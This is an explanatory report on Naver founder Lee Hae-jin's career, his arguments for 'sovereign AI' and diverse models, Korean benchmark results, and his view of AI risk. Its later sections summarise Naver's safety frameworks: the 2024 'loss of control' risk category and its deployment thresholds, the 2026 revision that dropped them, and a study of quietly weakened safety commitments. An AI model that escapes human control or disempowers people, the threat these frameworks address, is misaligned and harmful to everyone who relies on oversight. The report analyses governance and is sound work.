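# Lee Hae-jin, founder of Naver: views on AI sovereignty and AI risk

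## Who is Lee Hae-jin, and what posts has Lee held at Naver?

Lee Hae-jin founded Naver, the South Korean internet company, in 1999 and has chaired its board of directors since 26 March 2025. Naver runs the country's leading search engine and has built its own large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, runs the company day to day.

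If South Korea's government wants AI made at home, Naver is an obvious candidate to build it, because the company already has the Korean-language data, engineers and data centres. Lee's views therefore carry weight in Korean AI policy, and Lee has at times taken part in the discussion in person. KED Global's *Naver to build sovereign AI, says founder Lee after return* (2025) places Lee at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Naver is also interested in customers abroad. Gordon (2024), in *The CEO leading ‘Korea’s Google’ in its battle against Big Tech*, reported that it was working with the oil company Saudi Aramco on an Arabic language model. Lee may well be sincere in arguing that the world should not depend on one or two AI systems, but Naver also stands to gain customers if others agree.

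Lee avoided publicity for most of this career. *AI가 깨운 '은둔의 경영자'···네이버 이해진, 경영 전면서 광폭 행보* (정, 2026), a report for the Korean news site Newsway, describes Lee as a "reclusive manager" whom AI has brought into public view.

### The posts in order

Lee studied computer science at Seoul National University and at KAIST, a science and technology university. Lee then joined Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's computer services company, where Naver began as an internal project. Lee turned the project into an independent company in June 1999. In July 2000 Naver merged with Hangame, an online games business, and in 2001 the merged company took the name NHN. The games business split off again in August 2013, and the rest of the company became Naver Corporation.

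Naver's website lists Lee's posts in order but gives no dates for those before 2025. Korea WHO's *Lee Hae-jin*, a profile from August 2025, adds the post of chief strategy officer, also without years. The dates from 2017 onwards are more certain, and most appear in The Korea Times' *Naver founder Lee returns as company board chief*.

| When | Post |
|---|---|
| Before June 1999 | Employee of Samsung SDS |
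| From June 1999 | Founder and chief executive of Naver.com |
| 2001 or later, until March 2017 | Board chair of NHN, which became Naver in 2013; also chief strategy officer of NHN, years not given |
| March 2017 to 2018 | Director and global investment officer |
| 2018 to March 2025 | Global investment officer, with no seat on the board |
| Since 26 March 2025 | Inside director and board chair, with a term that runs to the 2028 shareholders' meeting |

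It is unclear exactly when Lee moved from chief executive to chair. Lee must have become chair of NHN between 2001 and 2013, the only years the company used that name, and by December 2013 Korean newspapers were calling Lee the chairman of Naver. Neither Naver's list nor the Korea WHO profile narrows the date further.

As global investment officer, Lee worked on Naver's overseas business. In a May 2023 letter to shareholders, Choi credited Lee with advising on the growth of the messaging app LINE in Japan, the deal that combined LINE with a company in the Japanese group SoftBank, and the purchases of Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction, and Poshmark, an American marketplace for second-hand clothes. These were among Naver's largest projects in those years. Lee also chairs A Holdings, the joint venture with SoftBank that came out of the LINE deal.

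Reports disagree on how long Lee was away because Lee left in two steps, giving up the chair in March 2017 and the seat on the board in 2018. By the return in March 2025, Lee had been out of the chair for eight years and off the board for seven, but had stayed at the company throughout. Daum News' *Naver founder Lee Hae-jin returns to board, aims to drive AI growth* gives the count as eight years. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Hae-jin, Leading the Charge for 'AI Naver' This Time*, from February 2025, applies the seven-year count to the chair, with Lee returning "as chairman of the board after seven years", and 정 does much the same.

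Lee gave up the post of global investment officer on returning to the board, but *Hae-Jin Lee*, a page on the French investor site Zonebourse, still listed Lee as in charge of Naver's global investments in 2026.

### Why the board wanted Lee back

Shareholders elected Lee as an inside director, meaning a director who also works in the business. The new board met later that day, elected Lee its chair and reappointed Choi as chief executive.

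Explaining the appointment, Naver said its directors believed the company needed someone who could set its own medium- and long-term direction in a time of "AI transformation". They held that Lee had led Naver through the arrival of the internet and then the smartphone with its own strategies. Naver expected the appointment to strengthen its position in AI and bring stability to Choi's second term.

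The Korea Times linked Lee's return to a fear that South Korea was falling behind in AI, and quoted an unnamed industry observer who compared the move to Larry Page's return as chief executive of Google in 2011. KED Global cited the arrival of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. Both outlets put sovereign AI in their headlines, but the phrase does not appear in Naver's announcement. The announcement puts Choi in charge of "On-Service AI", a strategy of building AI into search, shopping and other existing Naver services. Lee did talk to reporters about dependence on foreign platforms after the meeting, so the journalists had grounds for their headlines, but the board's published case for the appointment was about corporate strategy.

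### What the chair decides and what the chief executive decides

Lee is not Naver's chief executive, and only the board can elect its chair. Some coverage gets these facts wrong. The Asia Business Daily headlined an article *Return of CEO Lee Hae-jin*, and KED Global wrote that shareholders' votes had restored Lee to the chair.

Under Article 43 of Naver's articles of incorporation, the board decides all important business matters. It can set up subsidiaries abroad, and it can issue new shares to investors of its choice, up to a fifth of the total, for purposes such as bringing in new technology. It also appoints the representative director, Choi, who legally acts for the company.

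The chair's formal powers on the board are small. The chair calls meetings with three days' notice, but if the chair refuses without good reason, another director may call one. Articles 43 and 44 give the chair no casting vote. Korean law does not favour the chair either. Inside and outside directors have equal votes, as Park, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corporate Governance 2026*.

Naver's board has seven directors, of whom three are insiders (Lee, Choi and the finance chief, Kim Hee-cheol) and four are independent. A quorum is three fifths of the directors, or five of the seven, and a motion passes with a majority of those present. If all seven attend, the three insiders need at least one independent director's vote. If only five attend, including all three insiders, the insiders can pass a motion alone.

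As representative director, Choi speaks and signs for the company, directs all its operations, and calls and presides over shareholders' meetings, though the board must first resolve to hold them. So a large investment would normally go to the board, while Choi would normally decide on the design of a product or the release of a model. The division is not exact, because Article 43 sets no sum above which a matter counts as important.

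Lee had no vote on Naver's board between 2018 and March 2025, and since then has had one vote in seven and the power to call board meetings. This affects how much of Naver's conduct anyone can attribute to Lee.

Lee's formal position probably understates Lee's influence. In the 2023 letter, Choi insisted that Lee, with less than 4% of the shares, had neither nominal nor de facto control of Naver, but an earlier edition of Korea WHO's *Lee Hae-jin*, from August 2024, called Lee the company's "de facto leader". The letter is more convincing about control in the strict sense. Naver's *半期報告書* (2025), the half-year report that the company files in Japan, puts Lee's holding at 6,129,725 shares on 30 June 2025, or 3.87% of the total. Lee was the third-largest shareholder, behind South Korea's National Pension Service with 8.98% and the American fund manager BlackRock with 6.05%. Zonebourse gives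 the same number of shares at the end of 2025 but a stake of 3.91%, because the total number of shares had fallen by 1%.

Lee's 3.9% stake is too small to outvote the other shareholders. But in the 2023 letter denying that Lee controls Naver, Choi also called Lee a source of "guidance, counsel and entrepreneurial advice" and listed the takeovers on which Lee had advised. A founder whom managers consult on their biggest deals has considerable power even without holding office. Choi also wrote that authority over Naver lay with an "unaffiliated" board, five of whose seven members were independent, including the chair, Byun Dae-gyu. That assurance no longer holds, because Lee now chairs the board and the number of independent directors has fallen to four.

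### Naver's business and its rivalry with Google

Search is still Naver's main business, followed by online shopping. KED Global reported that the two brought in 64% of revenue in 2024, the first year total revenue passed 10 trillion won. Naver also has payments, cloud computing and web comics businesses and, through its venture with SoftBank, an interest in LINE and Yahoo Japan.

Naver is one of the few local search engines that lead Google in their home markets, and Gordon notes that it has done so without government intervention. By Gordon's figures, Naver had 59% of the Korean search market in September 2023 and Google had 31%, although Google's revenue was about forty times as large.

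Gordon's explanation, which comes from Bernstein Research analyst Bokyung Suh, is that Naver was the first to cater to Korean tastes. Users liked its home page, which was crowded with icons, links and animations. Google launched a bare Korean search page in 2000, but it did not catch on, and Google took six years to move to a fuller one. By then Naver had overtaken Daum, the Korean portal that had been ahead of it. Korea WHO gives much of the credit to Knowledge iN, a service Naver opened in 2002 where users answer each other's questions. The service gave Naver a large stock of Korean writing for its search engine to use.

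Lee's case for home-made AI relies on this history, which supports it up to a point. It shows that a smaller company with better local knowledge can hold a market against a giant. But building a search page that suited Korean users in 2000 did not take billions of dollars, and Gordon reported in 2024 that investors doubted whether Naver could keep up with American rivals spending that much on AI.

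### HyperCLOVA X and "sovereign AI"

Naver introduced HyperCLOVA X, a family of large language models focused on Korean, in August 2023. It was the basis for a chatbot, CLOVA X, and an AI search service, Cue. Naver said it had trained an earlier version, HyperCLOVA, on 6,500 times as much Korean data as GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. Naver has also released HyperCLOVA X SEED, a version that is free for anyone to use, according to *Choi Soo-yeon*, Fortune's profile of the chief executive.

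Opinions of the model depend on what people compare. In April 2024 Gordon cited studies in which it beat OpenAI's GPT in Korean. In March 2025 KED Global called its performance "unimpressive" beside bigger global rivals and its contribution to Naver's business trivial. The Korea Times wrote that its limits made it hard to compete directly with Google and Meta. A model may handle Korean very well and still be weaker at most other things, which would matter more to a Korean company choosing a model to write software.

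HyperCLOVA X is Naver's main example of "sovereign AI". Broadly, the term means AI that a country or an organisation can build and run with its own data, infrastructure and people, but sources differ on how much has to be its own. KED Global defines it as a nation's capability to produce AI that fits its own values, regulations and interests. Fortune's profile describes Naver's idea more loosely, as AI shaped to a country's culture and circumstances, without specifying who makes it. Choi moved further from the national meaning in the interview with Gordon, describing a model that "best understands" the traits of its particular user, which could be a company, a government or another group.

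A model could meet some of these definitions and fail others. If an American company trained a model on Korean law, history and slang and rented it to the government in Seoul, the model could meet Choi's definition and perhaps Fortune's. It would fail KED Global's, because South Korea would have produced nothing and the owner could withdraw or change the model. None of the three definitions specifies whether the chips must also be Korean, which matters for Naver because Nvidia is its partner.

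In February 2025, a month before Lee's return, Choi said that Naver was open to working with large foreign technology firms and with outside language models, and that talks were under way. This looks like a retreat from sovereign AI under the strict definition, but not under Choi's, because a customer's needs come first and a foreign model may sometimes serve them best.

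## What has Lee said about sovereign AI and dependence on foreign platforms?

Years before Naver had a language model to promote, Lee complained about foreign internet companies over taxes, regulation and market share. Since 2024 Lee has mostly argued for diversity, meaning many search engines and AI models made in different places.

### Testimony to the National Assembly, 2017 and 2021

Lee first testified to South Korea's parliament on 30 and 31 October 2017, when lawmakers asked about Naver's power. The company had just admitted moving an article critical of the K League, the professional football league, off its main sports page at the league's request, according to Daum's *Naver founder faces heavy scrutiny over portal's news manipulation, influence* (2017). Lee apologised. Asked about Naver's 70% share of Korean web search, Lee replied that Google had about 90% of the world's internet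 advertising.

HeraldK's *Will Google, Apple be more transparent in tax?* also quotes Lee telling the lawmakers that Google and Facebook "don't pay taxes and create no jobs" in Korea. According to Korea Exposé's *Naver Goes 'Water Demon' in Escalating Beef with Google*, Lee named Google 14 times, and a Korean technology paper accused Naver of trying to drag a rival down with it. Google Korea called the statements "inaccurate and misleading" and said it employed hundreds of people and paid what the law required.

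Nobody outside Google could settle the tax question in 2017, because its Korean arm was a limited liability company and did not have to publish audited accounts, as it does now. According to figures in Financial News' *Google pays 18.7 billion won in taxes, Naver pays 601.4 billion* (2026), Naver's corporate tax for 2025 was about 32 times Google Korea's. Google does pay tax in Korea, but Lee had a point about the disparity, which Financial News attributes to large foreign firms booking most of their Korean revenue with affiliates abroad.

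Lee appeared before a parliamentary committee again on 21 October 2021 and answered a question about platform regulation. Kang and Boo (2021), in *Lee Hae-jin of Naver*, quote Lee as saying that YouTube, Instagram, Netflix and TikTok were "encroaching on the market, and we are losing market share." The list includes a Chinese-owned platform as well as American ones. Lee feared that rules written for American companies would restrict Korean ones, and pointed out that Naver and its Korean rival Kakao had been able to help during the Covid-19 pandemic because they ran domestic services. That last point comes closest to the later case for sovereign AI, because it suggests that a country may need companies it can call on in an emergency.

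By May 2024, Lee's argument had become cultural. At the AI Seoul Summit that month, he called for diverse models that respect each region's values, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*.

### The shareholders' meeting of March 2025

Lee's best-known remark dates from 26 March 2025, the day Lee rejoined Naver's board. Speaking to reporters at Naver's headquarters in Seongnam after the shareholders' meeting, Lee called it "very sad" that the world used only one or two search engines, and said the same of AIs, according to the translation in The Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Lee Hae-jin*. 매일경제's *Naver founder returns to board, emphasizes firm's role in AI era* quotes Lee as saying it "would be a sad reality" if the world relied on so few.

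The first version describes the present and is hard to defend, since most Koreans were searching with Naver. The second is a warning, which fits better with what Lee said next, that the diversity of the internet "must be preserved", because that implies the diversity still exists.

Lee also told the reporters that Naver would protect diversity with its "proprietary technology", as KED Global reported, and rejected the idea that generative AI would end search portals. None of the three outlets quotes Lee using the phrase "sovereign AI" that day. Lee called a world with two AI systems sad but did not explain why it would be worse than a world with twenty.

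### The argument of June 2025

Lee gave a fuller explanation on 5 June 2025 in Silicon Valley, to an audience of about 200 people from the start-up business. The occasion was the launch of Naver Ventures, the company's American investment arm. Naver published excerpts, in which the argument runs as follows:

1. When Google appeared, Lee expected an "information gap" to become a gap in competitiveness. People who could not find good information in their own language would fall behind, so Lee decided to build a Korean search engine.
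2. Most of Google's results drew on English pages at the time. Naver got its Korean material from its users, who answered each other's questions and wrote blogs and forum posts.
3. Search engines at first competed on their algorithms, the methods they used to rank pages. The algorithms grew alike, and data became what set one engine apart from another.
4. Large language models will go the same way. Developers now compete on performance, but "there will be a time when all LLMs reach a similar level", and data will again make the difference.
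5. Countries and companies will therefore invest in storing and using their own data instead of relying on outside cloud services, and AI will become more specific to each country, region and field.

Lee's examples of the last step were Naver's work with Nvidia and local companies on a Thai model, and its projects in Saudi Arabia. Lee said Koreans had benefited from having both Naver and Google. Lee did not ask anyone to shut out American AI, and said the big technology companies' models should be used alongside specialised ones.

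The account of Naver's early history has independent support. Dae Sik Hong, interviewed in Truth on the Market's *The View from Korea* (2024), also says that Naver gathered a large amount of Korean content when little existed. This content gave Koreans an alternative to Google, but Hong adds that it also created a search environment in which users circulated within Naver's portal.

The argument is weakest between its fourth and fifth steps. If models do become alike and data matters most, a hospital or ministry with valuable data could keep it at home and run a foreign model on it. Lee's premises support owning data, and perhaps the computers that hold it, but they do not show that a country needs its own language model. The case for spending billions to build one weakens if all models are about equally good.

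### David and Goliath

At the same event, Lee compared Naver to David fighting Goliath. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Haejin*, he said that to win, David "must focus quickly and throw a single stone well". He said Naver was still picking up the stone and first needed basic technology such as language models and cloud computing. Lee conceded that Naver was behind the United States and China, had too little money and too few people, and would struggle to overtake them in general-purpose models in the short term.

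Lee wants Naver to compete through specialised AI, above all for shopping. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Chairman Lee Haejin* quotes Lee as wanting to "stake everything on" the battle to secure data, and as saying that even the biggest technology companies have trouble finding out what people actually buy. Lee listed services that give Naver this information: Smart Store (its platform for online shops in Korea), LINE and Yahoo in Japan, and Wallapop (a second-hand marketplace in Spain). Lee gave the same reason for buying Poshmark in the United States, and also wanted to build up blogs and online communities there, as Naver had in Korea.

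This is a sensible plan for a company that cannot outspend its rivals. But it depends on a Korean company collecting data from Japanese, Spanish and American shoppers, which is in tension with the forecast that countries will want to keep their data to themselves.

### The San Francisco summit of July 2026

Lee returned to the theme on 24 July 2026, at an AI summit in San Francisco attended by South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung. Lee Hae-jin said that Naver's dream was not a world in which one or two groups rule and manipulate the internet and AI. *네이버, 엔비디아·브룩쉴드서 14.6조 투자 유치…이해진 "새 단계 도약"* (박, 2026) and *이해진 "엔비디아·브룩필드, 네이버에 14.6조원 투자⋯새로운 도약 계기"* (정, 2026) report this statement in the same words. In the same speech, he announced that Nvidia and the asset manager Brookfield would invest $10 billion in Naver.

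Lee's criticism had sharpened since March 2025. Lee had then called a world with two AI systems sad, and was now talking about who would control people through them. Lee also said that diversity required many AIs to be able to emerge and operate for each country, group and individual. This standard is more demanding than one national model per country, and it applies to Naver in Korea as much as to Google worldwide.

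### Are language models reaching the same level?

Lee predicted that language models would converge but gave no date, so a gap between them in 2026 cannot refute his forecast. It can show how far off convergence is and whether Korean developers have an advantage in Korean in the meantime.

Korean developers have reported encouraging results from their own tests. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning version of Naver's model, shows it ahead of similar-sized models on most Korean text tests, though EXAONE 4.0, from the Korean company LG, did better on KoBALT. On K-MMBench, a Korean test of image understanding, Naver's model scored 88.1, below the Chinese model Qwen3-VL at 91.1. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that Solar Open 2, from the Korean start-up Upstage, had the highest average on Korean tests of all the models compared.

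The choice of models for comparison explains much of this. Upstage compared Solar Open 2 with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, the small, fast versions of American models. It left out the largest closed models. Naver's Korean text results are also comparisons with models of about the same size.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, did include the large American models. They wrote programs that generate logic puzzles, each with one correct answer, and tested 15 models on 7,500 of them. Some puzzles were the same in English and Korean. Others existed only in Korean and required models to name a relative from a chain of family relations, work with the traditional calendar and units, or take apart and rebuild syllables of Hangul, the Korean alphabet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three American models,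 the smallest of the Chinese Qwen models and all four Korean models.

| Model (developer) | All tasks | Shared puzzles, in Korean | Korean cultural tasks | Hangul syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 84.9 | 82.3 | 81.8 | 87.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 78.3 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 (Google) | 73.6 | 73.7 | 67.6 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 32.5 | 38.8 | 20.5 | 12.3 |
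| EXAONE-4.0 (LG) | 25.1 | 30.2 | 17.8 | 0.0 |
| Solar-100B (Upstage) | 14.1 | 17.4 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| Mi:dm-2.0 (KT) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (LG) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

The American models lost only one or two points when the shared puzzles were in Korean instead of English. They had trouble with the script on ciphers, where Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 scored more than 20 points lower in Hangul than in Roman letters. But the four Korean models solved none of the Hangul ciphers.

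These results are evidence against the idea that a Korean developer starts with an advantage in Korean, but Choi and colleagues did not test Solar Open 2 or Naver's HyperCLOVA X. Two of the Korean models were also allowed less than half the usual length for their written reasoning. The puzzles depend more on reasoning than on knowledge, so a model that fails at ciphers could still answer questions about Korean tenancy law correctly.

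Tests of knowledge have the opposite bias. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 7,340 questions from CLIcK, a benchmark on Korean language and culture, and two versions of KMMLU, which is built from Korean exams. It found that 61% of the questions required only recalling a fact or rule. Naver and Upstage both use tests from these families. A good score on them may therefore mean that a model has absorbed a lot of Korean text, which a company with Naver's data should be good at.

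Kim and colleagues then tested whether models could apply the knowledge. They wrote 287 new questions that relied on the same facts as existing ones but made those facts harder to apply, for example because two rules competed and only one governed the case. Among the errors made by three leading Korean models (K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open), the share that came from misapplying knowledge rose from 37% on the original questions to 77% on the new ones. Such errors persisted even when the researchers supplied the facts. The researchers had started from questions that at least two of the three models got wrong, so the figures do not represent everyday performance. But they suggest a limit to Lee's argument, because more Korean data can fill gaps in what a model knows but may not help a model that misapplies a rule it has been given.

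On this evidence, Korean models may have caught up with open-weight models of their own size, but are not close to the best American models in Korean or English. The 2024 studies in which HyperCLOVA X beat OpenAI's GPT in Korean no longer reflect the state of the field. Lee's case is stronger for private data. OpenAI can train on Korean web pages, but it cannot see what people buy through Smart Store. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested whether such records make a shopping assistant better.

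Naver's cloud subsidiary has drawn a different conclusion from the convergence in model performance. Bae Seong-jun, an executive there, told a forum in Seoul in October 2026 that foreign models were becoming a more realistic option because performance was levelling up and open-weight models were spreading. *"컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권"* (최, 2026) reports that Bae defined sovereign AI as the ability to build, run and change the whole system by domestic decision, even on foreign chips and models. These are Bae's words, not Lee's. They are more consistent with Lee's premises than a demand for a domestically built model would be, and they also suit a company that sells cloud services.

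### Naver's interest in the argument, and its power at home

Kim Myung-joo, president of the International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, supports sovereign AI and thinks it is the right strategy for Naver, which cannot match the spending of OpenAI or Microsoft. But in The Asia Business Daily's *Niche Strategy Is the Solution to Capital Disadvantage*, Kim found it "somewhat uncomfortable that Naver, not the government" had started the discussion, because people could take it as a request for state help. Kim warned that Naver would become a domestic monopoly if only it survived, and wanted the government to support a consortium of AI companies.

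When a parliamentary committee visited Naver's headquarters in February 2025, Choi asked for measures to promote the industry, and the committee pledged policy support for AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *On-site Visit to Naver 1784 on the 19th*. Lee rejoined the board a month later.

Lee's argument is not wrong just because Naver profits from it. The monopoly objection is stronger because it applies Lee's own standard. If reliance on one or two systems is bad for the world, it is presumably bad for Koreans too. The 2017 football article showed the power of a dominant portal, when Naver took an unfavourable story off the page where most readers would have seen it after a sports body asked. Lee replied at the time that Naver is small beside Google, which is true of the world market but does not address the position of Korean readers and advertisers who have to deal with Naver.

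Some evidence suggests that Lee takes the problem seriously. While he was global investment officer, young employees pressed Naver to expand further in Korea, but a director resisted, citing government concern about the company's dominance. Naver officials told KED Global that this caution mirrored Lee's views. The caution may have reflected concern about concentration or just fear of regulators.

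Lee's openness to foreign partners answers a different worry, that sovereign AI is disguised protectionism. Asked in March 2025 about working with big technology companies, Lee said that Naver should collaborate "if there is something to collaborate on", and mentioned Nvidia. *엔비디아, 네이버 지분 4.54% 확보…AI 팩토리 동맹 본격화* (변, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since arranged to take 4.54% of Naver. Such partnerships make it hard to call Lee an isolationist, but they don't help smaller Korean AI companies, which would have to compete with a Naver backed by Nvidia.

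### The LINE dispute of 2024

In 2024 Japan's government used a sovereignty argument against Naver. Around 70% of Japan's population uses LINE, the messaging app that Naver developed. Its operator, LINE Yahoo, belongs to a joint venture that Naver and SoftBank own equally and Lee chairs.

In November 2023 attackers got into LINE Yahoo's servers, and more than 440,000 personal records leaked. Investigators traced the breach to Naver's cloud business. Seunghwan Kim writes in *Japan-Korea LINE conflict is more about data sovereignty* that Japan's communications ministry then issued administrative guidance, a formal instruction to a company, on 5 March 2024 and again on 16 April. The ministry told LINE Yahoo to protect users' communications and improve its security, and the government pressed for Naver to transfer its shares to SoftBank.

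Many South Koreans were furious. SeungJung Kim, in *Unstoppable data war in the information age*, writes that Japan cited its "national security" and that Koreans saw an attempt to snatch a Korean product, which revived memories of the Japanese occupation. The South Korean government promised a firm response to any forced sale. Japan feared that a foreign company could access most of its people's data, much as the United States feared with TikTok. Seunghwan Kim thinks the South Korean government missed this issue, and wanted South Korea to protect its own data as carefully.

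Japan had a stronger case for demanding better security than for demanding a change of owner. LINE Yahoo could separate its systems from Naver's and fix the weakness without changing owners, and SoftBank's ownership alone would not have stopped an attacker. But better security would not remove the worry that a foreign shareholder might one day use or withhold the data. Lee relies on the same worry when he warns against dependence on American platforms.

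A year after the dispute, Lee told the Silicon Valley audience that countries would stop relying on outside clouds for their data. At the same event, Lee counted LINE and Yahoo in Japan among Naver's sources of data. A Japanese official worried about foreign control of LINE would have agreed with most of the speech. Lee could reply that Naver is not one of the one or two companies that dominate the world, but LINE is the dominant messaging service in Japan.

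## What does Lee see as the risks of AI?

Lee's main statement on AI risk is a speech to the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. He spoke at the leaders' session, which President Yoon Suk Yeol hosted with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, according to The Korea Times' *Naver founder calls for different AI models to reflect cultural diversity* (2024). AI companies used the summit to promise to measure and limit severe dangers from their most capable models, while Lee talked mostly about culture, history and children.

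### The Seoul speech

In the main passages of his remarks, which Naver published, Lee said that a search engine returns many results for a keyword and lets users choose among them, while an AI "usually provides specific answers right away", which leaves them fewer options. He said this affects children and teenagers in particular, and called it a critical element of AI safety.

Lee then applied the point to whole societies, arguing that if a few AIs dominate, people's view of history and culture will narrow to the answers those AIs give, and that this will shape the future. He concluded that safety requires many models that show different perspectives and understand the culture and circumstances of their region. He thought such models would preserve each country's cultural identity and help young people see history from several sides. He also offered Naver's help to countries that want sovereign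 AI.

To make the point, Lee quoted the ruling Party's slogan from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: "Who controls the past controls the future", and whoever controls the present controls the past. In the novel, the Party has clerks rewrite old newspapers so that the record always agrees with it. In Lee's scenario, the records could remain unaltered in libraries and on websites but still drop out of common knowledge, because people stop looking beyond the answer on the screen.

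The quotation also weakens the case for Lee's remedy. Orwell's Party, which has a monopoly on what citizens can learn about the past, is their own government rather than a foreign technology company.

### Does a single answer narrow people's views?

Search and AI do differ, but Lee overstates the difference. A search engine also decides what people see by ranking the results, and a portal can bury a story among plenty of links, as Naver did with the football article in 2017. An AI can put several views into one reply. If a Korean student asks about the islets that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima, a chatbot can explain both countries' claims in a paragraph, while a page of Korean search results might mostly argue Korea's side.

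Lee's best reply would be that most people accept the answer they get. A twelve-year-old doing homework will ask who owns the islets, not for a survey of the claims. The developer's choices then determine whether the other view appears and how much space it gets. Several developers would at least make different mistakes, whereas if one company serves most of the world, its mistake or slant reaches all its users at once, and few of them have another answer to compare it with.

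That is a good argument against relying on one or two AIs, but not for having one model per country. A Korean child who uses only a Korean model still gets a single answer, so each user might have no more choice than before, even though the world would have a more diverse set of models.

A national model could even leave users worse off, because a government that owns, funds or licenses the only local model can press the developer to teach the official version of history. Naver already has projects in Saudi Arabia, where the state restricts political speech. In Seoul, Lee promised to support "responsible" models that respect each region's values, but in the published passages he doesn't say who decides what those values are when people in the region disagree.

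Lee can answer that he has never asked for a national monopoly. He has said that Koreans gained from having both Naver and Google, and by July 2026 he wanted many AIs, for groups and individuals as well as countries. On this reading, people in each country could choose from several models, including foreign ones, and a national model would be one more option. This meets the objection, but it also means that competition protects users and that the nationality of any one model matters much less.

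Lee claims that people who rely on single answers end up with narrower views, and that locally built models express different values from American ones. He cited no evidence for either claim in the passages Naver published. NOLLI and KLEAR don't provide it either, because their Korean puzzles and exam questions measure reasoning and knowledge, not opinions. Researchers could test the claims directly by asking Korean, American and Chinese models the same disputed questions, and then comparing the views of people who relied on one model with those of people who searched instead.

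Naver has better support for a more modest claim, that safety work needs local data. It pointed to a large Korean dataset, presented at a 2023 computational linguistics conference, that it built to reduce bias on delicate subjects such as religion. Developers who test only for American stereotypes could easily miss Korean ones. But Naver shares parts of this research publicly, so a foreign developer could use them too. The dataset therefore supports the case for training and testing models on Korean material, wherever the developer is based.

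Lee's warning now applies to Naver's own search engine, which has added generated answers through AI Briefing and AI Tab. If a single answer limits what young people learn, Naver, as Korea's leading search engine, is a more immediate concern for Korean teenagers than a hypothetical world with two AIs.

### The safety framework Lee announced

In the speech Lee said that Naver would publish a safety framework the following month, and it did so on 17 June 2024. The framework deals with very different risks from the ones he had just described. In Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), the company set out two:

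- **Loss of control**, which Naver defined as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species".
- **Misuse**, such as using AI to develop biochemical weapons.

To address the risk of loss of control, Naver aimed to assess its most capable ("frontier") systems every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. It suggested using the amount of computing power as an indicator of that increase. Computing power is easy to measure, but it may not reflect gains from better data or training methods. Naver did not specify what test result would count as dangerous.

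The rules on misuse were more definite. Naver sorted systems by whether they had a general or special purpose, and by how much they needed safeguards:

| Purpose | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

The bottom-right box is the high-risk finding, which Naver describes as something that might occur "in theory". In its softer June 2024 announcement, Naver promised to withhold systems that need extensive safeguards, whatever their purpose, until it had reduced the risks enough.

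### The 2026 revision

Naver replaced these rules on 7 July 2026 with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which covers services instead of individual models. The framework aims to protect life and physical safety, protect economic value, and prevent unjust discrimination. Naver applies these aims to users, the wider public and what it calls the AI service ecosystem.

Naver no longer has a category for loss of control and has dropped the quarterly assessments. A service in a high-risk field now gets an impact assessment before launch if its expected impact is high, and further evaluations after launch. Naver says it will use its evaluations to determine whether a service meets its safety standards, which implies that some could fail, but the new risk table has no "do not deploy" box.

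Naver made the change because its services now combine several models, some from outside the company. Song Dae-seop, who leads its AI safety policy, said the task had grown from making one model safe to running services safely for tens of millions of people (Lee So-hyun, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, Edaily). This is a sound reason to add checks on services, because a model that is harmless in a translation tool could do damage in a shopping agent that spends people's money.

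It is a poor reason to drop the checks on models. In the same document, Naver describes agents that reason and act autonomously within limits users set, and says it is introducing such agents. Loss of control becomes more relevant as products become more autonomous. Naver does promise to examine risks that "need to be newly defined", so it could restore the category.

Zhu (2026) measured the change in *Silent Revision*, a study of twelve revisions to AI companies' safety frameworks. Zhu matched each commitment in an old version with its counterpart in the new one, then checked whether a reader could learn what had changed from the company's own account. For Naver, Zhu counted 24 material changes. Eleven weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and nine were additions.

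In its account, Naver clearly identified seven of the 24 changes, mentioned eleven more without giving their direction or substance, and left out six. The seven include the end of the old assessment cycle, because Naver said in its press release it was replacing its single performance-based criterion. Other companies did about as badly. Across the eight revisions that came with some explanation, companies did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, compared with 71% for Naver.

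The exact counts are less reliable than the overall findings. Claude models did the first round of coding and the repeat checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu also had only an English summary of Naver's 2024 framework to compare, which inflates the number of additions. But anyone can confirm the two most important changes by reading the documents, since the loss-of-control category and the "do not deploy" box are in the first document but not the second.

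Lee has some responsibility for the revision, though it is hard to say how much. Both versions make the board, or its risk management committee, the final decision-maker on AI safety, and Lee was chairing the board when Naver published the revision. But he has only one vote, and the document does not record who approved it.

### What Naver promised in Seoul

Naver was one of 16 companies that the UK government named as signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. Four more joined later. The commitments are voluntary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their main terms, under which each company agreed to:

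- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable"
- explain what it will do if a model reaches a threshold
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

Companies also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments and to publish details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

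Naver published its framework less than four weeks after promising to do so. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had not published one. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes Naver among the companies that have published a framework.

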